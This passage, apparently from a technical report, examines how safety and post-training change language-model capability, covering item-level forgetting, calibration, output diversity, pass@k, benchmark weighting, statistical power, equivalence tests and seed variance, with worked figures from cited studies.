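Whether such a swap matters depends on the test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that facts aren't interchangeable, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. The argument is weaker for school arithmetic, where two problems may test the same skill and a model may solve one and miss the other by luck.

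### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some items appear lost only because the model guessed right the first time and wrong the second. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many, assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random.

A random guess is wrong k − 1 times out of k, so there is on average one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. If a is the model's accuracy, the share of items it gets right by luck is

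lucky share = (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1)

For an item to be lost by chance, the model has to guess it correctly before training and get it wrong afterwards. Harmon and colleagues multiply the two shares:

chance forgetting = lucky share before × (1 − accuracy after)

They subtract this from F, and set the result to zero if it is negative.

Harmon and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10%. The share of questions answered correctly by luck before training is 20% ÷ 3, or 6.7%. Multiplying that by the 30% of questions the model gets wrong afterwards gives 2%, so the corrected forgetting is 8%. They reported "about 6%" in October 2025 and repeated that figure in the 2026 version, but it doesn't follow from their formula.

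The correction for backward transfer is the same amount, so the difference between B and F doesn't change unless one of them would fall below zero.

The formula may still remove too little. It assumes that an item answered correctly by luck is no more likely than any other item to be wrong the second time, but a model that still doesn't know the answer will guess wrong three times out of four. Suppose accuracy is 80% both times and the model's knowledge hasn't changed. It knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%. Guessing alone then turns 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 5% of the items from right to wrong. The formula removes only 1.3%, so 3.7% of the items would wrongly count as forgotten.

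Real models probably don't guess independently on each run, which makes this error smaller. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that seems to have changed little in its last stage of training, had a corrected forgetting of 1.3%. With independent guessing on four-option questions, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Harmon and colleagues also ran every test at least three times and tried a second measure that counts only items where two runs of the same model agree. The second measure showed much the same pattern.

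### Which subjects models forget

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models, each a model before and after a stage of further training. They divided their benchmarks (12 according to the main text, 18 according to the appendix) into about 100 smaller tests and grouped these by subject. These are the corrected results for three pairs, as percentages of items lost and gained. R1-8B and s1.1-32B are models that the SafeChain studies later trained for safety.

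| Subject | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, instruction tuning | R1-8B, reasoning training from a base model | s1.1-32B, reasoning training from a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.6 lost, 2.8 gained | 29.0 lost, 2.8 gained | 7.5 lost, 4.6 gained |
| General knowledge | 14.3 lost, 10.2 gained | 11.7 lost, 10.8 gained | 2.3 lost, 11.3 gained |
| Language | 10.3 lost, 7.9 gained | 10.4 lost, 12.1 gained | 4.9 lost, 6.6 gained |
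| Liberal arts | 7.8 lost, 5.5 gained | 9.4 lost, 10.3 gained | 3.9 lost, 5.0 gained |
| Science and technology | 7.0 lost, 10.4 gained | 6.4 lost, 19.3 gained | 3.3 lost, 7.6 gained |
| Logic | 6.9 lost, 11.5 gained | 4.8 lost, 28.9 gained | 2.8 lost, 5.7 gained |
| Mathematics, written answers | 3.0 lost, 20.3 gained | 0.6 lost, 49.2 gained | 1.4 lost, 32.2 gained |

Overall, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B lost 8.9% of items and gained 8.6%. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.3 points, and someone who looked only at that figure might have concluded that instruction tuning changed almost nothing.

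The large losses in culture come from only two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films. The small losses in written mathematics can also mislead, because a model can only lose the ability to solve problems it could solve before. Before instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could solve only 11.8% of the mathematics problems, so losing 3.0% meant losing about a quarter of those it could solve. In culture it also lost about a quarter, 16.6% out of 66.9%.

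In the study, models usually forgot less when they were larger or when their training data covered more subjects. In instruction tuning, forgetting fell from 13.0% for the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to 8.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The highest figure was 28.8%, for OpenMath2, an eight-billion-parameter model trained narrowly on mathematics.

These comparisons cover post-training in general, not safety training alone. They show that large swaps can occur while the score stays steady, but not how large the swaps are when a model learns to refuse. Harmon and colleagues also caution that some items that seem forgotten may be suppressed rather than lost. When they gave models specialised in code a chat prompt without examples, forgetting appeared much larger, mostly because the models wrote their answers as code.

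Anyone with the item-by-item results of a safety-trained model and its baseline could calculate F and B without further testing. Harmon and colleagues published their item-by-item results.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. On multiple-choice tests, researchers usually measure confidence as the probability the model assigns to its chosen option. This probability may differ from the confidence level the model gives in words when asked how sure it is.

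The usual metric for calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

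In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI found that RLHF hardly changed the model's average score on a collection of exams but made its calibration worse.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found the same pattern in smaller public models. They compared base models with instruction-tuned versions from the same developers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

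| Model | Accuracy before → after (%) | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2 → 14.2 | 0.07 → 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 → 29.8 | 0.02 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 → 39.8 | 0.02 → 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 → 47.8 | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 → 28.1 | 0.06 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 → 32.8 | 0.04 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 → 43.1 | 0.06 → 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by at most 3 points, rising for three models and falling for four. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose at least fivefold for all seven. After training, Qwen2.5-7B was right 43% of the time and had an ECE of 0.45. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 88%. Hu and colleagues measured average confidence directly for the Gemma models on GPQA, and it rose from around 40% to over 90%.

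Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure whether a model's confidence still distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. A model may be far too confident overall and still be more confident when it is right. In that case, a developer can fix much of the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which spreads the model's probabilities more evenly without changing which answer is most probable. If the model is equally confident about everything, its confidence won't help users decide which answers to trust, even after rescaling.

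Hu and colleagues tried a different remedy, mixing the parameters of the base and instruction-tuned models. On GPQA, a mixture of 70% tuned and 30% base Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0%, higher than either the base model (31.5%) or the tuned one (29.1%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. However, toxicity increased with the base model's share of the mixture, so recovering some of the calibration this way may reduce safety.

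Mixing doesn't always work, either. Harmon and colleagues found that it caused heavy forgetting with OpenThinker3, whose training had changed its parameters by about 20% of their original size, but gave small gains with the original OpenThinker, whose parameters had changed by only 1.8%.

Hu and colleagues use the term "instruction tuning" for all alignment-related training, so their results don't show how much of the overconfidence comes from safety training. Measuring that would require comparing a model's expected calibration error (ECE) just before and just after it learns to refuse.

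### Diversity

Testers measure diversity by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the replies. They can count how many replies are meaningfully different, or check whether each possible answer appears as often as it should. Accuracy scores usually don't reflect diversity, because one correct answer is enough for full credit.

Kirk and colleagues (2023) reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that a model's outputs were less diverse after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested tasks where lower diversity directly hurts performance. They compared base Llama-3.1 with four versions post-trained in different ways, at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

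In one task, West and Potts asked models to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The post-trained models chose 7 much more often, and Meta's own chat version chose it most of the time.

When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, the choice of metric changed the result. West and Potts compared how often each number appeared with how often it should appear, and three of the four post-trained 70-billion-parameter models did better than the base model on this test. They did so partly by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random. A truly random sequence of this kind has no repeats only about once in 650 tries, yet this was the most common result for every post-trained model. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, as truly random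 ones do.

West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program with access to the probability of each possible move. In rock paper scissors, the program played whatever would beat the model's likeliest move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's likeliest hiding place. A player can defend against such an opponent only by being unpredictable. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models. Tulu is a public training recipe, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

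| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The post-trained models also became more predictable after winning or tying a round. In a small poetry test, human judges found the base models' poems the most original, while post-training seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original.

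The post-trained models did better than the base models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular collection of benchmarks, so anyone using it to measure the change in capability would have found a gain. But as with the calibration results, the training covered much more than safety, and these experiments can't isolate the effect of the safety training.

More variety isn't always better. Hu and colleagues used SimBench to test how well models reproduce the spread of answers that a group of people gives. The base model's answers varied, but not in the way people's answers do, and it scored 7.7. The instruction-tuned model scored 18.2, so post-training helped here. A mixture of the two scored 20.4.

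### One attempt or several

Testers often give a model one attempt at each problem. They can instead allow k attempts and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct, a metric called pass@k. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two models with the same accuracy on one attempt can have very different results when they get ten attempts at each problem. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50% on one attempt, but within ten attempts the first solves 99.9% of the problems and the second still solves 50%. Training that reduces the variety of a model's answers could move it from the first pattern towards the second without changing its accuracy on one attempt.

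To estimate pass@k, testers usually collect more than k replies and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a correct one. If 2 out of 10 replies are correct, 56 of the 252 ways to choose 5 replies from the 10 include no correct one, so the estimate for pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Measurements of pass@k before and after safety training are hard to find. Huang and colleagues reported the cost as a loss of reasoning accuracy. Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model normally gives the same answer every time, so repeating their test wouldn't help. Anthropic reported success in any of three attempts on Toolathlon for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the two models had the same training, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of safety training.

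The loss from safety training could be larger or smaller when models get many attempts at each problem instead of one. West and Potts's experiments give some reason to expect a larger loss, if safety training also narrows the range of solutions a model tries. But extra attempts can get past occasional refusals, which would reduce the loss. A model that refuses a harmless problem 30% of the time and otherwise solves it will succeed 70% of the time in one attempt and 99.8% of the time in five. A fair test would also have to adjust the randomness of each model's replies separately, because a setting that suits the baseline may give the safety-trained model five nearly identical attempts.

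### Who is affected, and which changes are wanted

Someone who asks a factual question once and can't check the answer loses little when a model becomes less varied. But a programmer with automated tests can generate twenty solutions and keep one that passes, so a fall in pass@k hurts them even if accuracy holds steady. Lower diversity also matters to a writer who wants ten different ideas. West and Potts add that a system bargaining on a person's behalf may need to be unpredictable.

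Poor calibration mostly affects people who build systems around a model's confidence. For example, a company might send answers below 80% confidence to a human reviewer. If training pushes most confidence scores above 90%, the reviewer will see few of the wrong answers. Item-level swaps affect organisations that have already checked a model on their own questions. Harmon and colleagues mention law and medicine, where people may rely on a model for particular types of query. An update could make the model worse at those queries without lowering its average score.

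Sometimes a loss falls on a group of users that the main benchmark leaves out. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further on legal data. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by 0.4% relative to the original, but a measure of how well its performance held up in other languages fell by 16.4%. This wasn't safety training, but refusals can also affect some users more than others. Across 17 models, Zahraei and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.17) between a model's size and how much more it refused sensitive cultural questions than ordinary ones. People who ask sensitive questions therefore can't count on a larger model to answer them.

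Some of these changes may be the purpose of the training. Thede and colleagues similarly say that whether a change is harmful depends on the application. If a model used to answer a question about making a weapon and now refuses, the item counts as forgotten, even though the developer wanted the model to refuse.

Lower diversity can also be desirable when the request is harmful. If a model refuses such a request 99% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting an answer. To prevent this, the developer has to make the model refuse more consistently, which makes its replies to that request less varied. This justification is much weaker if the model also becomes less varied when it writes poems or solves mathematics problems, and an overall measure of diversity doesn't distinguish between these cases.

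The loss of calibration is the hardest to defend, because it has no obvious use in teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. After instruction tuning, Gemma-3-4B answered about 30% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 94%.

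## Averaging across benchmarks and allowing for chance

Researchers usually condense the results from several benchmarks into one capability cost. In general form, that figure is a weighted sum:

overall cost = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

where cᵢ is the baseline model's score on benchmark i minus the safety-trained model's score, wᵢ is the weight of that benchmark, and the m weights add up to 1. In a plain average, every weight is 1/m.

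Averaging benchmark scores with equal weights makes the 30 problems in AIME 2024 count as much as the 500 in MATH-500. After training on SafeChain, R1-8B solved 17 fewer MATH-500 problems and 8 more AIME problems. Weighting the two benchmarks equally gives a gain of 11.6 points, even though the model solved nine fewer of the 530 problems overall, a loss of 1.7 points.

Weighting by problem isn't neutral either, since the size of a benchmark often reflects how easily its makers could collect questions. If each benchmark gets equal weight, the average also depends on how people have divided a subject into benchmarks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of VTAB, a collection of 19 image-recognition tasks. Two of the tasks use the same pictures, so a plain average counts those pictures twice. A tester can average within groups of related tasks and then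 across the groups, but has to choose the groups.

### What each summary rewards

The table summarises the changes in R1-7B's scores on the six SafeChain benchmarks in several ways. Negative numbers are gains.

| Summary | WJ-40K | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, in points | 1.3 | −4.6 |
| Largest loss on one benchmark, in points | 24.8 | 6.7 |
| Mean of the percentage losses | 1.0% | −12.1% |
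| Fall in the geometric mean | 9.5% | −9.4% |
| Mean cost per point of safety gained | 0.02 | −0.32 |

The mean lets a gain anywhere pay for a loss anywhere else. With WJ-40K, the gain on HumanEval almost cancels the loss on LiveCodeBench.

The largest loss, or worst case, ignores gains, so it favours training that does no serious harm to any one ability. It can never shrink as testers add benchmarks, and chance inflates it because the largest measured loss is likely to include an unlucky error. If safety training changed nothing, but chance gave each of six measured differences a typical error of 3 points, the largest measured loss would still average about 3.8 points.

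Relative change divides the change in score by the baseline score, so each point counts for more when the baseline is low. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, Mistral's fall from 8.0% to 4.4% on MATH is a loss of 3.6 points, or 45% of its baseline score, while Llama's 13.1-point loss on MMLU is only 22%. However, a faulty baseline distorts relative change more than it distorts the change in points. R1-7B's 23.2-point gain on HumanEval becomes a 59% gain because its baseline score is a suspiciously low 39.0%.

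Percentage changes are also lopsided, because halving a score is a loss of 50% while doubling it is a gain of 100%. Halving one score and doubling another cancel out in the geometric mean, which for six benchmarks is the sixth root of the product of the scores. The geometric mean shows a much larger loss for WJ-40K than the other averages do, because the LiveCodeBench score fell to 37% of its original value.

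Cost per unit of safety rewards training that buys a lot of safety for the capability it removes. Cai and colleagues define it as

cost ratio = max(0, capability lost ÷ safety gained)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. For Qwen, training every attention head cost 27.0 points of capability, and training only the quarter with the highest conflict scores cost 22.1. The ratio nevertheless favours training every head, at 0.86 against 1.10, because that gained 31.3 points of safety instead of 20.0.

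The ratio fails when safety falls. If capability falls too, the division gives a negative number, which the formula turns into 0, the best possible result. LIMO-32B, which lost 8.1 points on GPQA and became slightly more harmful after training on SafeChain, would get a cost ratio of 0 on that benchmark. Anyone using the ratio should first check that the safety gain is positive and clearly larger than chance would produce.

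### Counting gains as zero

Some definitions of the safety tax count an improvement as no tax. The result then depends on whether the researcher sets gains to zero before or after averaging. R1-7B trained on WJ-40K lost points on four benchmarks and gained on two. The plain mean cost is

(5.3 + 4.0 + 6.7 + 24.8 − 23.2 − 10.0) ÷ 6 = 1.3

Setting each gain to zero before averaging gives

(5.3 + 4.0 + 6.7 + 24.8 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 6.8

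The same change turns SafeChain's average gain of 4.6 points into a loss of 1.4. The SAVeR² paper sets gains to zero only after averaging, so by its definition SafeChain imposes no tax on this model.

Averaging can hide losses, as their own results show. They report that their training method effectively eliminates the safety tax. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over five benchmarks by 0.5 points, so the tax is zero by that measure. But the model lost 3.1 points on MMLU, which has thousands of questions, and a 3.3-point gain on AIME, equal to one problem, offset that loss. Setting each gain to zero before averaging gives an average loss of 0.8 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average loss is 0.7 points, or 1.2 with gains set to zero, and the largest loss is 6.0 points, on LiveCodeBench.

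Leaving gains out is reasonable because someone who uses a model for contest programming doesn't benefit from its improvement on short exercises, but doing so also biases the estimated loss upwards. Even if training changes nothing, chance will produce small gains on some benchmarks and small losses on others. Setting the gains to zero keeps only the losses, which produces an average false loss of about 0.4 times the typical error. With a typical error of 5 points, the false loss is 2 points, and adding benchmarks doesn't remove it.

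### When different benchmarks give different winners

Dehghani and colleagues tested how much the choice of tasks matters by reanalysing published benchmark results. They took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, and ranked the models by their average score on every possible selection of tasks. The 70 ways to choose four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three models. On VTAB, rankings from single tasks had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the overall ranking, and some correlations were negative.

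These results concern rankings of many models, some with nearly equal scores, so small changes could easily reorder them. A capability cost compares only two models, but the choice of benchmarks can still change the result. When R1-7B is compared with its WJ-40K version on three of the six benchmarks, 12 of the 20 possible combinations show a loss and 8 show a gain. The results range from a loss of 12.3 points to a gain of 9.7.

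Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. Cardinal benchmarks average the models' scores across tasks, while ordinal benchmarks combine only the models' rankings on each task. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, implies that under a few reasonable conditions, the order of two models on an ordinal benchmark can depend on whether a third is included.

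Zhang and Hardt found, across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, that the more the rankings differed from task to task, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that should not matter. *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), the software for this kind of analysis, lists examples of such changes, including adding weak models and making inessential changes to the metric.

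A before-and-after difference uses only two models' scores, so a third model can't affect it, but the choice of metric still can. Testers sometimes rescale a four-option test so that random guessing scores 0 instead of 25, which multiplies every change by 4/3. Suppose a model loses 3 points on such a test and gains 3.5 on a written one. The average change is a gain of 0.25 points. If the four-option test is rescaled, the loss on it becomes 4 points and the average change becomes a loss of 0.25.

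A similar trade-off between diversity and stability holds for capability costs, though it follows from the weighted sum and not from Zhang and Hardt's experiments. A varied task set is more likely to include the ability that suffered, but its average depends more on the weights. Moving a share d of the weight from benchmark i to benchmark j changes the overall cost by d × (cⱼ − cᵢ), so the weights matter only when the benchmarks show different losses. For R1-7B with WJ-40K, moving 5% of the total weight from HumanEval to LiveCodeBench raises the cost from 1.3 to 3.7 points.

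The findings about rankings apply directly when a paper compares several safety methods and concludes that one reduces capability the least. Using fewer tasks to save money can also distort rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that random selections of tasks reproduced the full rankings fairly well on average, but in the worst case, on the SciCode benchmark, the correlation with the full ranking was −0.19.

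### How much chance can move one score

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For accuracy a on n questions, it is

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

For a score of 40% on 30 problems, the standard error is 8.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 22% to 58%. R1-7B's loss of 6.7 points on AIME is a difference of two problems, so it is very weak evidence of a drop in capability.

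This kind of error remains even if a model gives the same answer every time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool, because testers want to know about the skill, not those particular questions. Competition organisers don't choose problems at random, but the assumption still gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on which problems they chose.

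The simple formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this with one of Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. With an error of that size, InstructGPT's 14.45-point loss on DROP would still be too large to attribute to chance, but chance might explain the 2.71 points that RLHF took off the fine-tuned model's score.

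Part of the variation arises because a model's answers to the same question differ between attempts. Testers can reduce this part by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results. Under plausible assumptions, Miller calculates that the smallest difference between two models that a 198-question test would reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten.

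Miller advises against making answers less random just to reduce the error. A model with a 60% chance of solving a problem may solve it every time once its answers are less random, so a small change in ability can move the score by a whole problem or not at all. Greedy decoding, which Jiang and colleagues used, has this effect.

### Items lost and gained

Testers can measure a difference between two models more precisely than the separate standard errors suggest, because both models answer the same questions. With F as the share of items lost and B as the share gained,

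variance of the measured cost = (F + B − (F − B)²) ÷ n

The standard error is the square root of this. Items that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to it.

Suppose safety training loses 6% of items and gains 5%. To detect the resulting one-point cost, a tester needs enough items to give the study good power, which is the chance of finding an effect that exists. The convention is 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. Miller's formula for the number of questions then becomes

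n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (F + B − (F − B)²) ÷ (F − B)²

which gives 7.85 × 0.1099 ÷ 0.0001, or about 8,600 items. If the tester gave the two models different questions, and both scored around 70%, each would need about 33,000.

Few benchmarks have 8,600 items. If the same total share of items changes, MATH-500 can reliably detect losses of about 4 points or more, and AIME losses of about 17 or more. The largest loss among the six MATH-500 comparisons described earlier was 4.2 points, so most of those losses are too small to establish individually. Scores changed in the same direction in five of the six, but six coin tosses would give at least five tails about 11% of the time, and the comparisons weren't independent.

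How easily chance could explain R1-8B's rise from 5 to 13 solved AIME problems depends on the item-by-item results. If the model kept all five, it gained eight and lost none, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only 0.8% of the time. That probability rises to about 10% if it lost all five and gained 13 others.

The error of an overall cost depends on the weights as well:

standard error of the overall cost = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + wₘ²SEₘ²)

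If 11% of the items change on each benchmark, the standard error is about 1.5 points for MATH-500 and 6.1 for AIME. Averaging the two benchmarks equally gives a standard error of 3.1, which is worse than using MATH-500 alone, and AIME contributes 94% of the variance. Giving every problem equal weight lowers the standard error to 1.4. A tester who has other reasons to give AIME half the weight should at least use several years of the competition.

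### Why "no significant loss" does not mean "no loss"

A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A result that falls short of that level may mean there was no loss, or that the test was too small to detect it. In the earlier example of a one-point cost, with 6% of items lost and 5% gained, a test of 500 items has a power of only about 10%, so roughly nine in ten such studies would report no significant loss even though the loss is real.

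To show that a loss is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin, the largest change they would call unimportant. They then test separately whether the data rule out a loss and a gain larger than the margin. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin on either side of zero. Drug regulators use the same reasoning to decide whether a generic drug behaves like the original.

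With a margin of 2 points and a measured loss of 1 point, the two sample sizes give different verdicts:

| Items | 90% interval for the cost | Significant loss? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.4 to 3.4 | no | no |
| 8,600 | 0.4 to 1.6 | yes | yes |

The smaller study neither shows a loss nor rules one out. The larger study shows a loss of less than 2 points.

Claims that a method preserves capability need this kind of evidence, which takes many test items. If training has no average effect but changes the results on 11% of items, a study needs about 2,400 items for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 2 percentage points, and about 9,400 for 1 point. A developer who cares only about losses can test one side of the margin, which reduces the second figure to about 6,800. Choosing the margin requires a judgment about how the model will be used, because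 two points may be trivial for a chatbot that suggests recipes but serious for a program that checks prescriptions.

### Training the same model twice

Adding test items can't remove the variation between training runs. A run involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, which depend on a starting number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, which may have different capability costs.

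Whether this matters depends on the claim. A customer choosing whether to use a particular released model needs the capability cost of that model, and other runs are irrelevant. A researcher who says that a dataset or method has a certain cost is making a claim about all the models it might produce. For that claim,

variance = variance between runs ÷ number of runs + variance from the choice of items

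Suppose the cost typically varies by 2 points between runs. With one run and 8,600 items, the standard error is about 2.0 points, almost all of it from variation between runs. Averaging five runs would reduce it to about 1.0.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, examined this variation in DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Pollanen trained three seven-billion-parameter base models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) at 13 settings of beta, which controls the strength of the training, and repeated selected settings with five seeds. Fourteen short questions tested logic, arithmetic, formatting, handling of negation and resistance to false claims. The score was a margin that is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

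In the main series of runs, Mistral's logic margin was positive only at settings of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and was slightly negative at 0.009. Near these settings, changing the seed could reverse the sign. Mistral's results varied most between seeds at 0.006, where the standard deviation was about 0.13 for logic and 0.88 for resistance to false claims. For LLaMA it was about 0.02 on both. At 0.010, Mistral's margin for resisting false claims was +1.25 in the main run but averaged −0.75 over five seeds, so a team that trained only one model could have reported the opposite of the typical result.

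Pollanen also found that the order of training mattered. Over five seeds, Mistral's logic margin averaged +0.29 after 200 steps at a setting of 0.010, but −0.12 when those steps followed 200 steps at 0.020. The second procedure takes twice as many steps, so the extra training could explain part of the difference.

The evidence is limited. Only three of the questions test logic, and at a beta of 0.010 Mistral's overall logic margin of +0.04 combined one strongly positive result with two negative ones. A margin near zero can change sign without much change in ability. Pollanen used one training recipe at one model size, and the recipe was general preference training rather than refusal training. Pollanen also treats a higher beta as stronger pressure, which is debatable because in the usual derivation of DPO a higher beta keeps the model closer to where it started. The finding that seeds can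 matter still holds, but the size of their effect on benchmark accuracy after safety training remains unclear.

Published capability costs seldom help answer that. Cai and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds, which is better than a single run, but gave no measure of the spread. When Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal training of s1.1-32B, they measured a capability loss about half as large as the original. Without several runs from each team, we can't tell how much of that difference came from the seed and how much from the way the teams trained and tested the model.

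## Why there is no agreed task set

Researchers who measure capability cost choose their own benchmarks, and two teams seldom choose the same ones, as ten papers from 2025 and 2026 show. Researchers trained reasoning models in five of the papers: the two that disagreed about SafeChain; the one by In and colleagues; the one by Xie and colleagues; and the one by Sun, Liu and colleagues. Cai and colleagues trained chat models, as did Sun, Zhang and colleagues.

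The other three papers used different kinds of training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design safety training against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested a fine-tuning method called ABS-Align on four chat models.

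| Paper | Capability benchmarks | Metric | Baseline | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024, HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench | accuracy | reasoning model | −5.8 to −4.6 |
| Huang and colleagues | AIME 2024, GPQA, MATH-500 | accuracy | reasoning model | 7.1 to 30.9 |
| In and colleagues | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024, HumanEval | accuracy | reasoning model | 1.4 to 10.6 (SafeChain data) |
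| Xie and colleagues | GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro | accuracy, graded by a language model | reasoning model | 17.1 to 39.3; with their remedy, 9.1 to 15.5 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval, MMLU | accuracy, partly graded by a language model | reasoning model | −1.5 to 0.7 |
| Cai and colleagues | MMLU, CSQA, GSM8K, MATH | accuracy | chat model | 9.4 to 29.3 |
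| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | SimpleQA, GPQA, MMLU, IFEval, HHH, AdvGLUE | average percentage change, safety tests included | chat model | 1.7 to 9.0; with their remedy, 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Tice and colleagues | MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K, PIQA, IFEval, PopQA, CUTE | average score | same model without the added documents | 2 to 4 |
| Chen and colleagues | MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval | pass or fail | model before training | no figure |
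| *Addition by Subtraction* | ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, MMLU, HellaSwag | change in score | chat model | −3.1 to −0.7 |

A negative cost is a gain. Most of the figures are plain averages of the published scores, and the ranges cover different models and versions of the training. Among the less familiar benchmarks, SimpleQA and PopQA test factual knowledge, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and CUTE tests knowledge of the letters inside words.

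The ten papers use 23 different benchmarks, 15 of which appear in only one paper. GSM8K and MMLU are used most often, in six papers each, but only three papers use both. Of the 45 pairs of papers, nine share no benchmark, 22 share one, ten share two and four share three or more.

Much of the overlap comes from the five papers on reasoning models, which cite one another's work and mostly test mathematics. Pairs of these papers share 2.4 benchmarks on average, compared with 0.9 for all other pairs. Researchers therefore seem to choose tasks that are customary within their own small community. Even papers that use the same software can test different tasks. *QA-LIGN* (2025) and Xie and colleagues both used the public program lm-evaluation-harness, but they share only one benchmark, GSM8K.

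The metrics differ too. Chen and colleagues disqualify a training method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original model's on any of their three benchmarks. This rule is lenient, since a model that originally scored around 70% on a 500-item benchmark could lose about 8 points and still pass.

### What a shared benchmark makes possible

Two of the papers report very different results for STAR-1, a safety dataset for reasoning models. Xie and colleagues measured an average loss of 17.1 points after training on it, while Sun, Liu and colleagues measured 4.0 on a model of the same size. MATH-500 was the only benchmark both teams used. Accuracy on it fell from 81.4% to 54.3% in the first study and from 92.8% to 90.4% in the second. The gap between the two losses is even larger on MATH-500 than on the averages, so the choice of tasks can't be the main reason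 for the difference. The starting models were different, and the training or scoring may have been too.

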